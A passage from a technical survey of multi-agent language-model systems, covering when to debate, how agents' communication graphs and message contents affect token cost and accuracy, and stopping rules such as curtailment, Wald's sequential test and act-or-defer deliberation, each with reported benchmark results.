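| Debate when the model's confidence is below 0.8 | 79.2% | 1,161 |
| Debate when the trained network calls for it | 82.0% | 1,300 |

Debating every question corrected 11.9% of the answers and spoiled 6.6%. The network started a debate on 13.5% of questions, and those debates corrected 7.1% of all answers and spoiled 1.7%. The corrections it missed were about equal to the errors it avoided, so it matched the accuracy of debating every question with a third of the tokens. Choosing perfectly when to debate would have raised accuracy to 88.5%. On grade-school mathematics, debating every question spoiled 14.0% of answers, and the network's selective debate was 8.4 points more accurate. On MMLU, selective debate was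 0.3 points less accurate.

The voting baseline in this experiment may be too weak. Fan and colleagues ran their models by default at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the output. If the vote used that setting too, its five answers would have been almost identical, which would explain why voting added only 0.7 points. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of drawing a few more independent samples when the first answer looks doubtful. The trigger that starts a debate could just as easily start a vote, so a designer who builds such a trigger should try both.

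## Choosing who reads what, and how much of it

When agents read each other's work, the amount of compute they use depends mostly on which agents read which messages and on what each message contains. These choices also affect accuracy, because a message can spread a mistake as easily as a correction.

### What each arrangement costs to read

A communication graph shows which agents read which other agents' messages. In a chain, each agent reads the message of the agent before it. In a star, one aggregator reads everyone's message. In a tree, small groups each report to an agent that passes a summary up to the next level. In all-to-all reading, the usual form of debate, every agent reads every other agent's messages. A sparse debate limits each agent to a few peers.

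The table counts the tokens that agents read when every message is 800 tokens long, excluding the question and instructions. It covers one full pass for the first three arrangements and one round for the last two.

| Arrangement | Messages read by N agents | Tokens, 9 agents | Tokens, 81 agents | Most that one agent reads, 81 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | N − 1 | 6,400 | 64,000 | 800 |
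| Star | N | 7,200 | 64,800 | 64,800 |
| Tree, groups of three | 3(N − 1) ÷ 2 | 9,600 | 96,000 | 2,400 |
| Two peers each | 2N | 14,400 | 129,600 | 1,600 |
| All-to-all | N(N − 1) | 57,600 | 5,184,000 | 64,000 |

The chain reads least but needs 81 steps in sequence. The tree needs 40 extra agents to write the summaries.

The last column matters when the context window is small. If the window has room for W tokens of messages and each message has m tokens, one agent can read at most W ÷ m messages. A 32,000-token window holds 40 messages of 800 tokens, so a star of 81 agents won't fit. In the tree, no agent reads more than 2,400 tokens. Cutting the messages to 300 tokens would make room for 106 of them, which is enough for the star.

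Liu, Kong and Pei (2026, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*) prove that a star, in which every agent reports directly to one aggregator, is at least as good as any other arrangement if the context window is unlimited and the aggregator makes the best use of what it reads. The aggregator in a star sees every message, while a tree passes up summaries, which can only lose information. A tree is therefore useful for getting around the window limit, and designers have little reason to build one when all the messages fit in one prompt.

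A different weakness of chains is that each handoff can introduce errors. If an agent is right 90% of the time on a two-way question and each handoff reverses the answer 5% of the time, the answer is right only 73.6% of the time after five handoffs. A chain is worth the compute only if the later agents add something, such as a search result or a test run.

With few agents, it may hardly matter which agents are linked to each other. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, ran an existing system, MacNet, with six copies of the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Averaged over five benchmarks, the system scored 74.4% with the agents linked in a chain, 74.9% in a tree and 75.1% in a complete graph, which links every pair. A single copy of the model reasoning step by step scored 74.8%.

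### When a tree of agents strengthens a weak signal

Liu and colleagues also work out when a deep tree helps. For a question with two possible answers, they measure an agent by its advantage over guessing, μ, where accuracy is (1 + μ) ÷ 2. An agent that is right 55% of the time has μ = 0.10. Each layer of the tree changes μ in three ways.

1. Messages lose information. If the reader gets a vote wrong a fraction ε of the time, the advantage shrinks by a factor γ = 1 − 2ε, the fidelity of the message. Longer messages have higher fidelity.
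2. A majority vote strengthens a weak signal. For a group of b agents with independent errors, it multiplies a small advantage by g = b × C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) ÷ 2^(b − 1), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five.
3. Shared errors weaken the vote. In the simple model of error correlation used earlier, all agents answer alike on a share ρ of questions, and there the vote adds nothing. The factor drops from g to ρ + (1 − ρ)g.

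Together, one layer multiplies a small advantage by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

If α is above 1, the signal grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If α is 1 or less, the signal fades and accuracy falls toward 50%, no matter how many agents the tree has. The next table uses groups of five, ρ = 0.4 and agents that are right 55% of the time.

| Layers | Answering agents | Readers get 5% of votes wrong (α = 1.37) | Readers get 20% of votes wrong (α = 0.92) |
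| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 56.8% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 25 | 59.3% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 62.6% | 53.8% |

In the last column, 125 agents do worse than one. Even the better tree levels off at 96.4% accuracy because some votes go wrong at every layer. If the agents start above that level, the tree's answer would be less accurate than a single agent's.

Growing is not enough to justify the tree, since one agent with the whole budget would also improve. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's advantage grows as its compute raised to a power β. The tree's advantage grows as the number of answering agents raised to a power s, where s = log α ÷ log b. While signals are still weak, the tree can outgrow a single agent on the same budget only if

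s > β

The better tree in the table has s = 0.20, so it can beat a single agent only if doubling that agent's compute raises its advantage by less than about 15%. A majority of b votes can multiply a small advantage by at most √b, so s can never exceed ½. If doubling a single agent's compute raises its advantage by 41% or more, no tree of this kind can outgrow it.

The theory also gives a rule for dividing the budget between agents' own work and messages. Let c₀ = 2mb ÷ (b − 1) be the message tokens per answering agent, counting each message once when written and once when read. Each answering agent should spend β ÷ (s − β) × c₀ tokens on its own work, so the split is equal when s is twice β. For a fixed group size, the best message length rises with the budget, because higher fidelity helps more when there are more agents. These formulas count only message tokens for the summarizing agents,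 so they overstate the tree's performance if those agents also reason before they report.

Liu and colleagues tested the threshold only in simulation. They ran 50,000 trials with groups of five, γ = 0.6 and agents that were right 52.5% of the time, and varied ρ from 0 to 0.8. The results closely matched the formula, which puts the switch from growth to collapse at a ρ of about 0.24. The simulated agents followed the theory's assumptions, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show that language models behave this way. The simulated trees had ten and thirty layers, and even ten layers of groups of five would need almost ten million answering agents.

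The formula is still useful for ruling out a tree. A designer can estimate γ by having one agent put a known answer into a message of the planned length and measuring how often another agent reads it back correctly. If this estimate and ρ give an α near or below 1, the tree isn't worth building.

### Random peers and a short debate

Several recent systems learn or adapt the communication graph, for example by pruning links that seem to add little. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this beats a simple rule that each agent reads two peers, chosen at random each round. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debated questions from five tests for up to 14 rounds, counting their first independent answers as round one, and a majority vote chose the final answer.

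| Who reads whom | When the debate ends | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same two neighbors every round | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| Links learned from earlier questions | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| Pattern depends on how much agents disagree | Round 14 | 76.5% | 57,300 |
| Two random peers | Round 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Two random peers | When answers settle | 77.2% | 18,600 |
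| Two random peers | Round 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |

The accuracies are too close to rank because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 5 points on a single test. The difference in token use is large and consistent, and stopping at round 3 saved 78% of the tokens.

The adaptive rule in the fifth row measures how much the agents disagree and how many have just changed their answers. It stops the debate after two consecutive rounds in which both measures are low and the majority answer stays the same. It can't stop before round 3, so it could never have used fewer rounds than the fixed cutoff. Its extra rounds didn't improve the results enough to justify the tokens they used. A rule that could stop right after the first answers might use fewer tokens than the fixed cutoff, so this result doesn't show that adaptive stopping fails in general.

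The researchers repeated the experiment with three other OpenAI models on three of the benchmarks. Stopping at round 3 always used the fewest tokens. With GPT-5.6 Luna on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, it used 10,900 tokens instead of 46,800 and scored 58.7% instead of 54.7%. Stopping early hurt accuracy most clearly with GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, where the score was 91.3% at round 3 and 96.0% after the full debate.

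The table doesn't include a vote over independent samples with 12,400 tokens, so the study doesn't show whether even the short debate was worthwhile. The short debate is still a useful low-token baseline that any more sophisticated graph should have to beat.

### What a message should contain

An agent can share its full reasoning, which other agents can check, but it is long and may mislead them. Sharing only the answer takes a few tokens but gives them nothing to check. Sharing a probability or a few selected facts falls between these two options.

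In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) distinguish three ways a message can fail. It may leave out something the decision needs, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the reader may misuse the right ones. They tested each with small open models, mainly Qwen3.5 at 9 and 27 billion parameters, on made-up tasks whose correct answers they could calculate exactly.

When agents share only probabilities, they can leave out the facts needed to answer the question. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each agent alone can only give a 50% chance of a match. They can settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but not by exchanging those probabilities. In an ordering task built on this idea, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying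 facts gave it in all 60.

Combining agents' probabilities works well when each agent has separate evidence about the same thing. When three agents each read their own sensor, this recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings, provided the formula counted their shared information only once.

An agent can pick the right facts to send more easily when it knows the question. In another task, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, the pair answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked first, and 74 when the first agent sent what it could without knowing the question. But compressing all of the table to fit in 64 tokens worked as well as asking in every case tested.

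An agent can receive all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly. When a table of 1,024 entries was compressed into 256 tokens that still held everything needed, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 with up to 32,768. Shortening a message can therefore increase the reasoning its reader needs, so a designer should count both message tokens and reasoning tokens.

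*DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sends a calibrated belief, meaning a set of probabilities adjusted to match how often the agents have been right before. Three agents answer without seeing each other's work. A program groups matching answers and scores each group, and one coordinator model reads the question and the scores and writes the final answer. To score a group, the program multiplies each member's past accuracy by 0.5 plus its stated confidence, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by how often that combination of agents has been right when it agreed. It also applies discounts for badly formatted answers and for agents that tend to make the same errors.

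For example, suppose two agents with 50% past accuracy both choose A with confidence 0.8, and have been right 60% of the time when they agreed. A scores 0.6 × (0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.3) = 0.78. A third agent with 80% past accuracy chooses B with confidence 0.9, and has been right 80% of the time when it was alone in its choice. B scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.90, so the coordinator sees a 53% belief in B even though two of the three agents chose A.

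DarkForest, running three open models of 7 billion parameters, scored 76.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 71.8% for a majority vote and 57.4% for debate. On GPQA it scored 39.9%, slightly below the majority vote's 40.4%. It used 4,700 tokens per question on MATH, while a system that passes messages along a graph of agents used 13,800.

Most of this gain seems to come from the weights. When the researchers removed the coordinator and returned the highest-scoring answer, accuracy on MATH stayed at 76.8% and usage fell to 2,100 tokens. On a set of legal questions, the coordinator added 0.8 points. Unlike a plain vote, calibration needs questions with known answers, but a designer who has them can get nearly all the benefit without any model reading another's work.

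### Sending nothing until an agent asks

On long tasks, nobody knows in advance which discovery another agent will need. *Ask on Demand* (2026) describes a system in which three agents work on the same task in separate copies of an environment and share nothing by default. An agent can call a tool to ask for help, stating what it needs, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. A small trained model, the gate, approves or denies the request. If it approves, a text search finds the agent whose records best match the request, and a model writes a short reply quoting those records without interrupting that agent's work.

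To train the gate, the researchers replayed recorded runs up to the moment of a request. They then continued each run 5 to 20 times with the request approved, and the same number of times with it denied. The gate learned to approve requests that raised the team's average score, or that left it unchanged and saved tokens.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several apps, agents based on the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 62.8% of tasks with this system and 53.9% without communication. The system used 9% more tokens. Approving every request gave a completion rate of 56.7% and used 13% more tokens. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate rose from 42.5% to 45.5%, and the team used 8% fewer tokens than agents working alone.

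Comparing a team that asks for help with a larger silent team is fairer, because the extra agents let the silent team use at least as many tokens.

| Agents | AppWorld tasks completed, no communication | Tokens per task | Tasks completed, asking on demand | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 49.2% | 1.74 million | 57.5% | 1.88 million |
| 7 | 52.5% | 2.45 million | 64.2% | 2.63 million |
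| 9 | 55.8% | 3.09 million | 62.5% | 3.25 million |

Seven agents that could ask each other questions did better than nine that couldn't, and used fewer tokens, so extra compute doesn't explain the gain. A reliable check on the results would have helped far more than communication. At least one of the nine agents completed the task 88.3% of the time, but the team returned the attempt whose agent reported the most confidence, which was right only 55.8% of the time.

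Agents that work one after another have a related problem, because each can inherit a growing transcript. Rajib and colleagues give up to six agents a shared memory with two trained gates. One gate stores a new step only if it is relevant and doesn't repeat what is already there. The other selects which stored steps the next agent reads. Compared with having every agent read the full history, the system scored 70.6% against 70.3% on GSM-Hard and cost 40% less. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 89.8% against 89.1% and cost 53% less.

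Those savings probably came from early stopping, not from the gates' selective reading. Removing the gates lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on GSM-Hard and 6.3 on HumanEval, but it also lowered the cost on GSM-Hard and hardly changed it on HumanEval. Removing the part that decides when to stop raised the cost by 43% on GSM-Hard and 169% on HumanEval.

### What splitting the evidence costs

Sometimes agents must communicate because each has seen only part of the evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much this lowers performance on 32 puzzles that one model can usually solve alone. They gave each half of a puzzle to a separate copy of the model, let the copies exchange up to 50 messages, and compared the pair's score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle.

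Nearly all of the 11 models were less accurate on most puzzles than they were alone, and the weakest lost about half of their solo score. The loss was largest on spatial puzzles, where agents may describe the same grid with different coordinates, and smallest on puzzles about satisfying a list of constraints. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 out of 1, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A pair with one of each scored 0.73, which is above the average of those two scores.

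In failed conversations, agents tended to state facts that neither half of the puzzle contained, fail to ask for facts they lacked, answer before combining the two halves, and accept a proposed answer without working it out again. Adding an instruction against each of these faults to the prompt recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the loss. Without the instruction to recheck the answer, the recovery fell to about 10%, so that instruction is probably the one to keep if there is room for only one.

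These were artificial puzzles with only two agents, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real work. The comparison also assumes that one agent could have been given all the information.

### Signs of trouble

A designer can spot most communication failures in the logs. For example, if the team's first answers include the right one but its final answer is wrong, the agents may have copied a persuasive error. On MATH, Li and colleagues found that every method they compared scored well below the share of questions on which at least one agent had started with the right answer. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because no method can always tell which answer is right. But if a vote over the first answers would have done better than the debate, the messages are doing harm, and the designer should have the agents share less reasoning or keep them separate.

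Another sign is that facts known to only one agent never appear in a message. The designer can list these facts and search the transcript for each. Agents in the hidden-facts test described earlier rarely passed on everything they knew. A reasonable first remedy is to ask agents to list their evidence before giving an opinion, or to let them question each other.

When input tokens outgrow output tokens, the team is spending its budget on reading. With a 200-token question and 800-token answers, an agent that reads two peers takes in 1,800 tokens to write 800. An agent that reads seven peers takes in 5,800. If output costs five times as much per token as input, reading two peers costs less than half as much as writing the answer, but reading seven costs 45% more. When reading costs more than writing, the designer should cut the number of peers each agent reads or shorten the messages before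 adding another agent.

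## Deciding when to stop

In the sparse debates of the previous section, a fixed cutoff of three rounds worked as well as Wang and colleagues' adaptive stopping rule and used fewer tokens. A rule that decides when to stop separately for each question is therefore worth using only if it improves on a fixed cutoff. It is most useful when questions vary a lot in difficulty, because four answers may be enough for one question while twenty may be too few for another.

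### When the remaining votes can't change the result

The safest rule is to stop a majority vote once the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than are still to come. If nine agents are due to vote and the first five agree, the other four can't change the result. If the first seven split 4–2–1, the leader is two ahead with two votes to come, so a tie is still possible and voting has to continue. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) calls this rule curtailment, its statistical name. The best plan in the earlier three-call example, which makes a third call only if the first two disagree, follows the same rule.

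*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to nine models from seven companies. Five models answer in parallel, since a majority of nine takes at least five votes, and the others then answer one at a time until the result is certain. The models most likely to be in the majority go first, so that the vote settles sooner. To rank them, EMS finds earlier questions similar to the new one and checks how often each model agreed with the final vote on those questions.

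| Method | Agents run | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine agents vote | 9.00 | 7,381 | 87.0% |
| Five random agents vote | 5.00 | 4,065 | 85.6% |
| Random order, stop when settled | 6.32 | 5,121 | 87.0% |
| Fixed order, most reliable first | 5.71 | 4,966 | 87.0% |
| Order chosen for each question (EMS) | 5.84 | 4,123 | 87.0% |

Stopping early alone saved 31% of the tokens, and choosing the order raised the saving to 44%. EMS ran slightly more agents than the fixed order did but used fewer tokens, since the fixed order favored strong models that write long answers. On a set of algebra problems, EMS took 14.2 seconds per question and the full vote took 26.3, because the full vote has to wait for the slowest of the nine models.

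EMS ranks models by how often they agree with the majority, not by accuracy, so it tends to first call models that share the majority's mistakes. On GPQA, it stopped early on a wrong answer for 37 of 198 questions, and the full vote was also wrong on 30 of those. The full vote should have been wrong on the other seven too, because later votes can't overturn a settled result. The difference may come from models answering differently when run again.

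A designer can save more compute by accepting a small chance of disagreeing with the full vote. Suppose nine agents answer a two-way question in random order and the system stops if the first four agree. The full vote would go the other way only if the other five all disagreed with them. In a 5–4 split, the four minority agents come first in 1 of every 126 orderings, so this rule disagrees with the full vote at most 0.8% of the time.

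Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, find the best rule of this kind for random forests, which classify data by a vote among many simple decision trees. Their rule is a table that gives the probability of stopping at each possible vote count, such as 19 positive votes out of 20. They calculate the table with linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. The calculation assumes only that the trees run in random order, so it works even if the trees make the same errors. For example, if a forest of 101 trees would vote negative overall, the chance that 19 of the first 20 trees vote positive is less than 1 in 50,000. On most of their datasets, the rule ran a quarter of the trees or fewer and disagreed with the full forest at most 0.1% of the time.

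Savings that large need many voters, and few language-model systems have a hundred. The rule also only limits disagreement with the full vote, so if the full vote is wrong, stopping early will usually give the same wrong answer.

### When more samples probably wouldn't change the leader

One model can always produce another sample, so a vote over its answers has no last voter. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, therefore ask which answer would win with unlimited samples. (Their "best-of" means a majority vote, not selection by a verifier.) After each sample, the system estimates the probability P that the current leader is the model's most common answer. To do this it generates 1,000 sets of answer frequencies that are plausible given the counts so far, with a small allowance for answers that haven't appeared yet, and counts how often the leader comes out on top. It then calculates

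evidence = s × P ÷ (1 − P)

where s is the number of different answers so far. Sampling stops when the evidence passes a threshold or the system reaches its maximum number of samples.

Under these settings, the evidence is about 37 after two matching answers, 89 after three and 204 after four, so sampling stops after four if the threshold is 100. If the first four answers split 3–1, the evidence is only about 8 and sampling continues.

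On 500 competition mathematics problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B needed about 3 samples on average under this rule to match a fixed vote over 10, and about 10 to match a vote over 100. The rule reduced tokens by a smaller proportion, because it stops early mostly on easy problems, where answers are short anyway. The number of samples needed grows with 1 ÷ Δ², where Δ is the gap between the frequencies of the two most common answers. A question with a gap of 0.1 therefore needs about 16 times as many samples as one with a gap of 0.4.

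The threshold expresses a degree of belief and doesn't cap the error rate. A system that checks after every sample has many chances to stop on a misleading lead, and several recent tests correct for this. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most common one, however often the system checks, but it requires the answer to be named in advance. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) removes that requirement and certifies that an answer has more than half of the model's votes. It uses a reward model to reach a verdict sooner, and a poor reward model can delay the verdict but can't invalidate it.

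Such guarantees can take many samples. The certified rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) can't stop before 53 unanimous answers at a 5% error rate, so the experiments use a looser rule that can stop after nine. *BARS* (2026) also has a certified mode but uses an uncertified one in its language-model experiments. It can decline to answer when its budget runs out.

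None of these tests can show whether the model's most common answer is right. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, with unlimited votes. On the other 10% of problems, more sampling would only increase the system's confidence in a wrong answer.

### Wald's test and a lead of four

Wald's sequential test is designed to find the right answer directly, but it requires knowing how accurate each call is. In the earlier two-way question, each independent call is right 70% of the time, and answers A and B are equally likely at the start. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. The odds therefore depend only on the size of the lead, so a 4–0 vote is as strong evidence for A as a 10–6 vote.

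If the designer will accept a 5% chance of error, the system should stop when the odds reach 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A lead of three gives 12.7 to 1 and a lead of four gives 29.6 to 1, so the system stops at a lead of four. The answer is then right 29.6 ÷ 30.6 = 96.7% of the time. The average number of calls for a lead of k is

k × (2a − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

where p is the accuracy of one call and a is the accuracy of the final answer. For a lead of four this is 4 × 0.935 ÷ 0.4, or about 9.3 calls. A fixed vote needs 19 calls for the same accuracy, and would still need about 14 on average if it stopped as soon as the result was settled.

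| Lead needed to stop | Answer is right | Average calls | Fixed vote of similar accuracy | Score after 0.02 per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 5 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 11 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 19 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 | 27 | 0.743 |

The last column uses the price from the earlier example, 0.02 per call, at which the best lead is three. A designer who can put a price on compute therefore doesn't have to pick an error rate.

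The number of calls varies widely around the average. A quarter of questions stop after four calls, while about 7% need 20 or more, so a real system also needs a cap on calls. Sequential calls are slow, but the first four can run in parallel because the test can't stop before the fourth.

Shared errors make this calculation wrong, because the odds multiply in this way only if the votes are independent given the right answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In the simple model of error correlation with ρ = 0.4, all calls give the same answer on 40% of questions. On those questions the system stops after four matching answers and is right only 70% of the time. On the rest it is right 96.7% of the time, so overall accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.967 = 86.0%. The error rate is therefore 14% instead of the 5% the designer asked for.

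The quickest stops are the least reliable. Every question with copied answers stops after four unanimous answers, and only 77% of the questions that stop there are answered correctly. Questions that take longer must have had some disagreement, so in this model their answers are independent, and 96.7% are answered correctly.

A higher threshold doesn't help with copied answers, because a fifth or a tenth copy adds no new evidence. The designer can use logged questions to measure how often four matching answers are right, and use that figure instead of the formula. Li and Hai fit a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then use it to choose how large a majority to require.

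### A trial of Wald's test on debate

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide when to end a debate. In each round, three agents (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) state their positions, and a judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The test calculates how many times more likely that score is if the agents have converged on a right answer than if they haven't, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. With 5% error targets, the debate stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94 (2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05), or after eight rounds.

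In a worked example with invented score distributions, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score of 0.60 adds about 0.9, so the agents continue. In the actual trial, Morandi estimated the distributions from 40 questions per task, then ran the debate on 200 others. Some runs had fewer than 200 usable answers.

| Test | Method | Calls per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
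| GSM8K | One answer each, then a vote | 3 | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 15 | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | Debate with Wald's test | 4.06 | 97.0% |
| MMLU | One answer each, then a vote | 3 | 94.4% |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 15 | 93.8% |
| MMLU | Debate with Wald's test | 32.0 | 94.2% |

On GSM8K the test used 3.7 times fewer calls than the full debate, but it stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, so the agents almost never debated. Each round takes three agent calls and one judge call, so the system was in effect a three-way vote with a judge added. The plain vote used fewer calls and scored two points higher, though that difference is four questions and could be chance.

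On MMLU, the judge's score was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.93 when the agents ended on the right answer and 0.95 when they ended on a wrong one, because agents answering multiple-choice questions usually agree whether or not they are right. The running total hardly moved, so 99.5% of debates went to the eighth round, and the system made 2.1 times as many calls as the five-round debate.

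When a stopping rule can't separate right answers from wrong ones, it should default to the method with the fewest calls. On MMLU the test defaulted to the method with the most, though Morandi argues that it worked correctly because it found no reason to stop. The 40 calibration questions had already shown that the two distributions overlapped, so a designer could have switched the rule off before running it.

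Forty questions may also be too few. If the agents are right 99% of the time, 40 questions will probably include at most one wrong outcome, so Morandi's estimate of how the judge scores wrong answers on GSM8K must rest on very few cases. Morandi also simulated scores correlated from one round to the next and found that error rates rose from about 1.6% to about 7%. The simulation didn't include questions on which the agents confidently agree on a wrong answer, which was the problem on MMLU.

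### Acting, continuing or asking a person

Some systems can hand a question to a person instead of answering it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, built a stopping rule around this option. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds, and after each round the rule does the following:

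1. It averages the agents' probabilities for each option and keeps two numbers, the probability of the leading option and its margin over the second. These two numbers are the state.
2. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration questions whose debates were in the most similar state at that round, and calculates how often their leading answers were right.
3. It subtracts one allowance for differences between those questions and the new one, and another for the luck of a finite sample. The result is a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right, and the rule keeps the highest of the three bounds.
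4. It returns the answer if the bound passes a threshold, and otherwise lets the debate continue. After the fourth round, it passes the question to a person.

The designer sets a budget β for wrong actions, meaning the largest acceptable share of all questions on which the system returns a wrong answer. The method splits it as

β = δ + α + ε

Here δ is the chance that the lower bound is too high because of an unlucky calibration sample, and ε allows for information about the debate that the two-number state omits. The rest of the risk budget, α, is the risk that remains when the system acts, so the threshold is 1 − α. In the experiments, δ is 0.03 and ε is 0.02. A risk budget of 0.33 leaves α = 0.28, so the system acts when the bound reaches 72%.

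The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, that the state is computed only from the debate so far, that the allowance for differences between neighboring cases is large enough, and that the full transcript does not reveal much more risk than the two-number state does. The last two assumptions are hard to verify, and any chance that they fail adds to the risk of a wrong action.

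| Test | Budget for wrong actions | Questions answered | Right among those answered | Wrong actions, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

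On BIG-Bench Hard, answering every question after the final round would have left about 8% of the answers wrong. Passing 16% of the questions to people cut that to 3%.

The error budgets are too loose to serve as safety limits. Few people would deploy a system whose guarantee allows wrong answers on a third of all questions, even if the measured rate is 3%. With these settings, the allowance for sampling error is 7.6 points even with 512 neighbors, so the bound can never exceed 92.4%, and the system would never act under an error budget below about 13%. GPQA had only about 218 cases to search, which limited the rule to 128 neighbors and the bound to at most 84.7%. A tighter guarantee would need many more labeled questions.

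The system used 9% to 12% of its budget on the first four tests in the table. This is not independent evidence of safety, because the researchers chose each budget on training data so that the system would use at most 10% of it. A simple threshold on the agents' confidence, tuned to answer the same share of questions, was about as accurate (96.5% against 96.4% on BIG-Bench Hard). The system's advantage is that it sets its threshold from a stated budget before deployment.

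Repeated calls to a verifier involve a similar trade-off between coverage and accuracy. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), a single call on each item gave the right verdict 65.8% of the time. A confidence-based rule with a limit of five calls gave a verdict on only 57.5% of items, but 90.3% of those verdicts were right.

### Difficulty and deadlock

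Even when a stopping rule doesn't raise accuracy, the point at which it stops shows which questions are hard. *Compute-Aware Mixture-of-Agents* (Gupta and Akash, ICML 2026 workshop) adds a check to mixture-of-agents that measures how well the answers agree after each layer. If they agree well enough, the system stops. If not, it chooses which agents to run next, up to a token limit. Across three pools of small models, the system answered 89% to 100% of questions correctly when it stopped after one layer, but only 0% to 40% when it used up the budget.

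The accuracy gains were less consistent. With a mix of two 3-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, the system scored 85.0%, five points above a single fixed layer, and used 1.4 times as many tokens. A vote over four samples also scored 85.0%. With three copies of one model, the adaptive system scored eight points below the single layer. Since the answers to questions that exhaust the budget are mostly wrong, the signal may be better used to send those questions to a stronger model or a person than to run more layers.

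A debate can also stop when it is clearly going nowhere. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, start with two different models and stop at once if their answers match. Otherwise the two debate, and a program watches for two patterns. In a deadlock, both agents keep their answers and still disagree (AB, AB, AB). In an exchange, each adopts the other's answer (AB, BA, AB). If either pattern occurs in two consecutive rounds, or the debate reaches its round limit, the system brings in more agents for a weighted vote. Some of these answer from scratch, and others read a summary of the debate. On MMLU, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B as the pair, the results by stage were:

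| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first answers matched | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| The pair agreed after debating | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| More agents voted | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Removing the adaptive stopping rule raised token use from 1,977 to 2,753 on MMLU and from 3,724 to 4,180 on GPQA. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU and was 2.5 points higher with the rule on GPQA, a difference of only five questions. This deadlock detection therefore saves compute without a clear effect on accuracy. It needs no training or calibration, so it is a sensible first addition to any debate. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) instead trains a model to decide after each round whether to continue.

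### How stopping rules fail

Most stopping rules treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct, so they also stop when agents agree on a wrong one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, with both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%. At that rate, they would agree on 76% of questions, made up of the 70% they both get right and 6% where they give the same wrong answer. About one in thirteen agreements would then be wrong, and a rule based on agreement alone could not detect them.

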